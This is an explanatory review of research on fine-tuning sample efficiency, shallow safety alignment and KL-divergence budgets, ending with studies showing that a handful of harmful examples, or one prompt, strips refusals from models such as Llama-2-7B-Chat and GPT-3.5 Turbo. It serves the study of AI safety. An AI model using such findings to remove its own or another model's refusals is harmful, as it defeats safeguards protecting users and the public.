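# Fine-tuning sample efficiency, shallow safety behavior and small optimization budgets

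## Safety training, refusals and ways to measure an optimization budget

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in stages. In the longest stage, it learns to predict text. In shorter, later stages, called fine-tuning, it learns to answer questions and decline dangerous requests. Anyone who has the finished model can fine-tune it again, and it often takes surprisingly little to change how the model behaves. Researchers who study sample efficiency ask how few training examples such a change needs. Others have found that training a model to decline dangerous requests mostly alters the first few words of its responses, which they call shallow safety alignment. Both lines of work bear on a common idea in AI safety, that a trusted model should stay about as safe as it was if any further optimization is small.

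### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

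Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the training text becomes more probable. Each adjustment is computed from a batch of examples and is called a gradient step.

A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues text rather than answering the user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a fine-tuned one on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with other politicians, gambling law and facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the fine-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

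Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model only on prompts paired with good responses. Other methods learn from preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of what people want. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a saved copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

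Safety training applies these methods to harmful requests, by showing the model refusals to imitate or rewarding it for refusing. The resulting refusals are uniform. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests. Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues trace the reliance on such openings to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the model writes. Once the model always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a response that begins harmfully, so training rarely corrects what would follow such a beginning.

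Researchers score refusals with a set of test requests and a judge. Qi and colleagues use HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and have OpenAI's GPT-4 label each response. The harmful response rate is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful. Researchers also call it the harmfulness rate or, when someone is attacking the model, the attack success rate. Llama-2-7B has a rate of 68.6% as a base model and 0% in its safety-trained version, while Gemma-7B's rates are 85.4% and 2.1%. Because the measure counts only harmful answers, a model that rambles off topic can score well without refusing anything. Small differences deserve little weight, because the same Llama chat model, with nobody attacking it, scores 0% in one of Qi and colleagues' tables and 1.5% in another.

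Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ can be as low as 1, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the size of the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

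### KL divergence, for one choice and for a whole response

The number of trained weights gives little idea of how differently the model now behaves. For that, researchers compare output distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and a reference distribution $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

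Take a harmful request with only two possible outcomes, refusal and compliance, and a reference model that refuses 99% of the time. If a fine-tuned model refuses half the time, its divergence from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. Other degrees of compliance give these values:

| Fine-tuned model complies | Divergence from a reference that complies 1% of the time |
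|---|---|
| 1% | 0 nats |
| 10% | 0.14 nats |
| 50% | 1.61 nats |
| 100% | 4.61 nats |

Raising compliance from 1% to 10% takes only about a seventh of a nat. Removing the refusal entirely takes 4.61 nats, the natural logarithm of 100. If the reference model complied once in a million times, the same removal would take 13.8 nats, so making compliance ten thousand times rarer in the reference model only triples the nats required.

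The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the 50% case gives 0.64 nats. RLHF normally puts the fine-tuned model first. Lambert explains that this makes the penalty large where the fine-tuned model often produces something that the reference model rarely would.

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and here the product form of the model's probabilities helps. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ splits into one term per token:

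$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

This is the chain rule, which *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves. The divergence of the whole response is the expected sum of its per-token divergences, where the expectation is over beginnings $y_{<t}$ that the fine-tuned model $\pi$ writes. If $\pi$ never writes some beginning, a change in how it would continue that beginning adds nothing to the sum.

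The total also doesn't show which tokens changed. If fine-tuning alters only the first token of a 300-token response, so that the model opens with compliance half the time, and every later token follows the old probabilities, the total is still 1.61 nats. The average is only about 0.005 nats per token, which makes the two models look almost identical even though the original refuses this request and the fine-tuned model complies half the time. For this reason, some researchers measure divergence token by token.

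### Training budgets and divergence budgets

A small amount of optimization can mean a small training budget or a small divergence budget. A training budget limits the number of examples, gradient steps, trainable parameters or bits of information used in fine-tuning. A divergence budget limits how far the output distribution may move from the reference model.

The least familiar unit for measuring training is the bit. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that each attempt at a math problem in reinforcement learning supplies about one bit, because it is scored as right or wrong. Supervised examples supply more, since the information in them grows with the number of tokens. A reinforcement learning run on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, the model used, has about 3 million parameters,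 and in the experiments it did as well as training all the weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by training only 13 parameters, which fit in 26 bytes. They needed reinforcement learning to do this, as supervised fine-tuning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy.

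Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, write a divergence budget as a constrained problem, with $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $K$ for the budget:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le K$$

They describe fixing a divergence budget in advance as the consensus method for avoiding over-optimization, and they distinguish $K$ from $M$, the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy reward. In practice, developers more often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, and some adjust the multiplier to keep the divergence near a target.

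Because the constraint averages over prompts, a large change on rare prompts barely affects it. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and the model in the table goes from 1% to complete compliance on those prompts alone, the average divergence rises by less than 0.005 nats. The penalty can also be implemented incorrectly. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a natural way to program it, differentiating the simplest estimate of the divergence, produces a gradient that averages to zero and so does not restrain the model. They report related mistakes in several open-source projects. Developers therefore have to measure the divergence after training to know whether a model is within budget.

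A training budget does not determine a divergence budget, or vice versa. If the only trainable parameter is a number added to the model's score for the token "Sure", a large enough value makes every response open with "Sure". The less likely the reference model is to open that way, the larger the divergence, so even a one-parameter limit puts no useful ceiling on it. Conversely, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ in a finished LoRA changes every nonzero trained parameter but leaves the product $BA$, and therefore every output, the same. A limit on the number of gradient steps is no better a guide to divergence unless it also limits the size of each step.

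In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same prompts using either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. Both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but models trained with reinforcement learning tended to end closer to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. The researchers argue that this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it reweights responses that were already fairly likely, whereas supervised examples can pull the model toward text it would seldom have written.

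### Why people want the budget to be small

People usually set a divergence budget because they distrust the reward. A reward model is most accurate on text like its training data, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the KL penalty as keeping the language model near such text, so that errors in the reward do limited damage. Some proposals build caution into how outputs are selected. For example, a quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction of the reference model's outputs instead of always taking the top one.

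A broader hope is that a model kept close to a trusted reference will also keep the reference's habits that the reward doesn't mention, including its refusals. Some evidence supports this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict how much a model forgets of its earlier skills from the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task with the starting model as the first argument. The size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not predict forgetting consistently. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models.

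I would not lean on the 71% too hard, a reader might say, and Chen and colleagues supply a reason.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the loss of performance on other tasks, and some cases where a larger divergence went with less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models on skills such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Refusing harmful requests is a different kind of behavior, and it may not survive fine-tuning under the same conditions.

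The choice of reference also matters, because staying close to a model can preserve refusals only if that model already refuses. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat does, but a model that stays equally close to the Llama-2-7B base model would preserve a harmful response rate of 68.6%.

Three findings give some reason to doubt this hope. Larger language models tend to learn a new behavior from less training than smaller ones. Training on a few harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate from 1.5% to 87.9% with six gradient steps on 100 examples. Safety training changes the output distribution mainly over the first few tokens of a response.

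If safety training changed the base model only slightly, a similarly small change may undo it, and a larger model may need fewer examples to make that change. It is unclear whether any optimization budget can be small enough to protect the refusals and still allow the fine-tuning that people want to do.

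## Experiments on model size and how much training a new behavior needs

The idea that larger models learn from less began with pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and found that the larger ones reached a given prediction error after fewer steps and less text. Fine-tuning is a different situation, because the model has already done most of its learning. Hernandez and colleagues studied it in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) by pretraining models on English text and fine-tuning them on Python code. They then estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed without the pretraining. When Python was scarce, this saving, $D_T$, followed

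$$D_T = k \, D_F^{0.18} \, N^{0.38}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant. Ten times the parameters multiplies the saving by about 2.4, while ten times the fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 1.5.

Aghajanyan and colleagues counted trained numbers instead of data in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They froze the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, drew a fixed random matrix $P$ and trained only a short list of numbers $v$:

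$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the fewest entries $v$ can have and still reach a set fraction, usually 90%, of the score from training every weight. For RoBERTa, an earlier language model, 200 entries were enough on a test of recognizing paraphrases. Intrinsic dimension tended to be lower for larger models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues found that a model could learn from a smaller set of human preferences if it had first trained on rankings from public sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange.

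Some of these studies count parameters, others count examples, and recent work counts bits. A training run can be small in one unit and large in another, so evidence that larger models need fewer parameters doesn't show that they need fewer examples. The experiments below all involve harmless skills, so they don't show whether size has the same effect when the training data are harmful.

### Fewer examples

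Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, came close to the ideal experiment, with the same tasks, the same examples and three sizes of one model family. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models on each of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which the language models of 2022 did badly. For comparison, they also put the examples in the prompt and left the weights alone. The average accuracies were:

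| Use of the examples | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 30 | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuning on about 150 | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Up to 30 in the prompt, no training | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |

The 9-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 30 examples than the 2-billion-parameter model did with about 150, so 4.5 times the parameters reduced the data needed about fivefold. But the largest model already beat the smallest by 27 points before fine-tuning, compared with 35 points after fine-tuning on 30 examples, so most of its advantage seems to have existed before fine-tuning. The table is good evidence that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given score, but much weaker evidence that they learn more from each example. Going from 30 to 150 examples helped the smallest model most, by 23 points compared with 10 for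 the largest, though the smallest also had more room to improve.

Model size made little difference on 11 other language tasks with at most 100 examples each, where accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 77.7% to 82.6% across the same range of models. The format of the training data could matter as much as size, even on the hard tasks. When Bornschein and colleagues placed solved examples before each training question, the smallest model reached 55.3% from the same 30 examples, slightly more than the 9-billion-parameter model reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

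To separate a head start from faster learning, one needs the whole learning curve. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured it for reinforcement learning on math problems, using seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With $L$ for the share of test problems that a model gets wrong and $D$ for the amount of training data, they fit

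$$\log L(N, D) = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Roughly, $E(N)$ measures the head start and $k(N)$ measures the speed of learning. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-k(N)}$. The speed cannot exceed $K_{\max}$, and a model of size $N_0$ learns at half that speed. A model nine times as large as $N_0$ learns at 90% of the maximum speed, so even larger models learn only slightly faster.

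In the fits, $k$ rose with model size and began to flatten after about 32 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the models up to that size predicted how the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same form. This is better evidence than the Gemma table that larger models learn faster rather than just starting ahead. The flattening also suggests that increasing model size eventually stops making learning faster. One weakness is that Tan and colleagues ordered the training problems from easy to hard, so a larger $D$ also means harder problems.

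They also held the total volume of training fixed and reduced the number of distinct problems, so that the model saw each one more often. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, and overfitting appeared only at 100 repetitions. A cap on distinct examples therefore restricts this kind of training very little unless it comes with a cap on repetition.

Part of the advantage in reinforcement learning comes from how often a model's attempts at the same problem get different scores. Tan and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that problem. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, logged how often this happens with groups of four attempts.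 Early in training, Llama-3.1-8B solved about 3% of its problems, and 90% of its groups had identical scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is about the same size, solved 46%, and only 35% of its groups had identical scores.

A larger model usually starts with more skill, so it should waste fewer training problems. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) fits this account. Under all four reward designs, a 7-billion-parameter model learned faster at first than the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. When the reward came only for complete success, the smallest model struggled to start learning.

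Fine-tuning can also help a small model more than a larger one. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to choose among listed options. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions into categories, a model with 0.6 billion parameters went from 22.2% to 60.5%. A 4-billion-parameter model started out strong and gained little outside the domains in its training data. The small model had more to learn, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of sample efficiency. The experiment did not measure how few examples each model needed, so it doesn't contradict the other results.

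The task matters at least as much as the size of the model. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, kept the model fixed, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and fine-tuned it on 30 tasks with between 50 and 5,000 examples. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the score before fine-tuning and 1 is human level, or the best score observed if that was higher. With $f(n)$ for the rescaled accuracy after $n$ examples, they define data efficiency as the average height of the curve:

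$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N} f(n), \qquad N = 5000$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, not parameters. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks but barely moved on others until the model had seen far more. That difference between tasks is much larger than the fivefold saving between the two smaller Gemma models.

Agreement between gradients predicted fairly well which tasks could be learned from few examples, but accuracy before fine-tuning did not. Je and Raffel took 32 examples on which the model had low confidence, computed the direction in which each one would move the weights, and measured how closely those directions matched. The rank correlation between this measure and data efficiency was 0.675. This is probably because, when gradients agree, a training step that helps with one example also helps with the rest, so a few are enough. By that logic, a very uniform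 behavior, such as opening every response the same way, should also need few examples, but Je and Raffel did not test one.

### Fewer trained parameters

Even rank-1 LoRA trains millions of parameters. TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues used to train only 13 parameters, can go down to one. To each weight matrix $W$ it adds a change $\Delta W$:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}$$

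The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of $W$, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest $r$ patterns, two in the main experiments, and freezes them. Each $P_i$ is a frozen $r$ by $r$ matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, and many weight matrices can share the same ones. With $u = 1$ and every matrix sharing, the whole model has one trainable number. Changing it changes all the layers at once, in directions fixed before training, and setting it to zero gives back the original model.

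When only a few parameters were trained, reinforcement learning worked much better than supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76% of GSM8K problems before training. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning brought it to 91% and supervised training to 83%. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that the gap between supervised training and training with a right-or-wrong reward comes from the information each method uses. Supervised training has to fit everything in a written solution, including details such as phrasing that have nothing to do with whether it is right. A right-or-wrong reward provides a single bit that shows whether the answer is right, which is what the training is meant to improve. The gap is consistent with this explanation but does not prove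 it.

The 13-parameter run trained few parameters but used a lot of data. The model made four attempts at each of about 7,500 problems in each of three passes, or about 90,000 attempts in total. The rewards could therefore have supplied up to 90,000 bits, which training reduced to a 208-bit update. The experiment doesn't suggest that the model could have learned from 13 examples.

Morris and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes and recorded the smallest update that reached 95% of peak performance. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, both in absolute number and as a share of their weights. Morris and colleagues infer that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

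A model that starts near its peak can pass a threshold like this with little improvement, so the last column of the table shows the gain from the small update divided by the gain from training every weight. The scores are averages over six math benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5 model | Trained parameters | Before | After | After full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
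| 3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| 7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| 7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| 7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |

With 16 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 of the 15.3 points that full fine-tuning adds, or 29%. With 13, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 9.8 of 14.9, or 66%. Part of this gap comes from two very small tests, AIME24 with 30 problems and AMC23 with 40, which together account for almost two thirds of the larger model's gain. Without them, the shares are 34% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger, a gap roughly half as large.

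Another problem is that Morris and colleagues took their baseline scores, from before training and after full fine-tuning, from an earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score before this training is 88.2% in that baseline, but 76% in the text on the 13-parameter result. If the two groups tested differently, some of the apparent gain may come from that difference. Size also can't explain the last row of the table. The math-specialized model has as many parameters as 7B-Instruct, but training 196 parameters gave it only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

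Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case a tiny update might only have to bring back something the model had already learned. They guess that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed the style, for example by making solutions longer. All their tasks were mathematical, and they caution that the result may not carry over to other fields.

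Kulkarni and colleagues reran TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, using a simpler scheme in which all weight matrices share the same trained parameters. With four parameters or fewer, GRPO changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama and Mistral by about 19 points on GSM8K, so the few directions TinyLoRA could reach apparently did not include a useful one for these two models.

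The rerun also suggests that training four parameters mostly made the Qwen2.5-7B base model more consistent in giving answers it already ranked highest, and taught it little new mathematics. Before training, the model solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when each token was drawn at random and 88.0% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Training raised the random-sampling score by 6.9 points and lowered the greedy score by 1.3. On MATH-500, it raised the random-sampling score by 6.9 points and the greedy score by 0.8.

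Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same problems, so the two sizes can be compared at equal numbers of trained parameters, although the study was not designed to examine size. With 16 trained parameters and randomly sampled answers, the larger base model gained 14.8 points on MATH-500 and the smaller one 1.1. For the math-specialized versions, the larger model gained 14.5 points and the smaller one 9.0. With greedy decoding on GSM8K, however, the smaller math-specialized model gained more, rising 17.1 points from 41.5%, while the larger one rose 14.2 points from 68.8%. Larger Qwen models therefore tend to respond more to tiny updates, though not on every measure, and an 8-billion-parameter model from another family may hardly respond at all.

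### Fewer bits and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a language model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of its possible styles and formats to use. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to users in general, not safety training in particular. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to train a pretrained model to follow instructions well. Researchers have cited results from small training sets, small updates and well-chosen prompts as evidence for the hypothesis.

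Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a more exact form by measuring all three kinds of evidence in bits. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

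The program $P$ can use the model's weights and standard software libraries, but its length includes only what it adds to them. This might be a prompt, the weights of an adapter such as LoRA, or a set of examples and the code to train on them. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one otherwise.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound. The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program, so for an adapter trained on a million examples, it counts only the file size.

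The measured programs were short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on BLEU, a standard translation metric, from 22.6 to 34.4.

The best method generally depended on the program's length. The shortest useful programs were prompts, which involve no training. Training on a subset of the data did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best at the longest.

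A larger model can need fewer bits of training data than a smaller one even if it needs just as many examples. The programs that contain training data store it in a form compressed by the model itself, and a passage to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that predicts the data better therefore needs fewer bits to store the same 100 examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models, only two of them from the same family, so their results can't establish how complexity changes with size.

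The encoding matters in the same way for parameters. Other researchers had compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. But for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that is still about 3 billion bits, roughly 100 times the 30 million bits that Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate for their whole GSM8K training set.

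Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, greatly reduced the program length that models needed to do well on GSM8K. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, and the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough for a strong score, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the results.

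Part of this collapse may come from practice on the test tasks, because the post-training data of both models included the training sets for GSM8K and for the instruction-following benchmark. Even so, not every ability in a pretrained model is easy to bring out. Some abilities were present in the pretrained weights but took megabytes or gigabytes to bring out fully, and far less after post-training.

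Critics of the hypothesis read it as a stronger claim. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) took it to predict that the gains from fine-tuning should run out after a few examples, but found that many tasks keep improving with much more data. Je and Raffel found a similar pattern on two large tests of general and medical knowledge, where their model stayed below about 75% of human level even after 10,000 examples.

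Both sides can be right, because the amount of training needed depends on the target score. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of about half a kilobyte, a gain of at least forty points. Reaching 78.4%, about six points more, took about 151 kilobytes, or some 275 times as much. Larger programs hardly improved on that score, which may mean that mastering the task takes far more information still. *LIMA* describes the early gains that take little training, while Raghavendra and colleagues describe the later gains that take much more.

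The main concern for a limit on further optimization is the start of a change in behavior, which takes little training. Even a partial change can do damage. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to measure how much easier an unsafe task becomes once a developer releases a model's weights. They measured only harmless tasks, so they don't estimate how many bits it would take to undo a refusal.

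## Experiments in which a few harmful examples remove refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, made the first systematic measurements of how little training it takes to undo refusals. They used two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta had published Llama's weights, so anyone could train it directly. OpenAI had not released GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, but customers could pay to fine-tune it on examples they uploaded.

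Qi and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on the HEx-PHI requests, which did not overlap with the training examples. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5. The harmful response rate is the share of responses that scored 5, meaning they carried out the request in full.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
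|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 US cents, and the one on Llama took five gradient steps. Going from 10 to 50 examples weakened Llama's refusals much further, while for GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples had nearly the full effect.

The fine-tuned models also refused less often when asked for kinds of help that were absent from the training data. For example, they would write malware without being trained to, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

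Other groups soon found the same thing in other models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They report, for example, that Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's refusals with 340 harmful examples, and that Lermen and Rogers-Smith reduced Llama 2 chat models' refusal rate on unsafe requests from 100% to about 1%.

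*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a single prompt reliably removed the safety behavior of 15 language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, while largely preserving their usefulness. Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the 15 include models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families, all released in 2025. It also reports that GPT-OSS-20B became more compliant in every harm category of a broad safety test, including those the prompt did not involve.

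### Training on harmless data

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues trained their two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples, even though the datasets are far larger.

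The effect persists in newer models, but it depends heavily on the training data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, using 1,600 harmless examples per run. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the LoRA runs on the seven models in their main comparison, compliance rose by at least that much in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 on Dolly and 15 on a set of coding instructions. The median rises were 22, 22 and 15 points respectively.

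Cao and colleagues found that training on two narrow tasks, the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and the medical exam questions in MedQA, mostly left refusals intact. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K with LoRA, it complied with no more than 1.4% of harmful requests. Differences in training settings or safety tests could explain the conflict, so one experiment isn't enough to call a dataset safe.

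Results also vary with the random seed, a number that fixes details of a training run such as the order of the examples. When Cao and colleagues changed only the seed, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, harmful compliance crossed the 10-point threshold with some seeds but not others.

Fraser and colleagues studied this instability with 150 saved versions of two small open models at different stages of fine-tuning. They measured the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that each version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion parameters scored 0.73 or 0.82 after the same training on Dolly, depending on the random seed. Scores also varied when they tested the same model repeatedly, because the software draws tokens at random. A difference of a few points between two single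 runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but the names they give, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are those of the developers' base models. If they did train base models, part of the rise in harmful answers comes from the models learning to answer requests at all, because base models rarely refuse to begin with. The results on seeds and repeated tests hold either way.

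In 2025, Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its score on unsafe requests went down. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, in which case the result does not show what fine-tuning alone would do to the model.

### Teaching new abilities or exposing old ones

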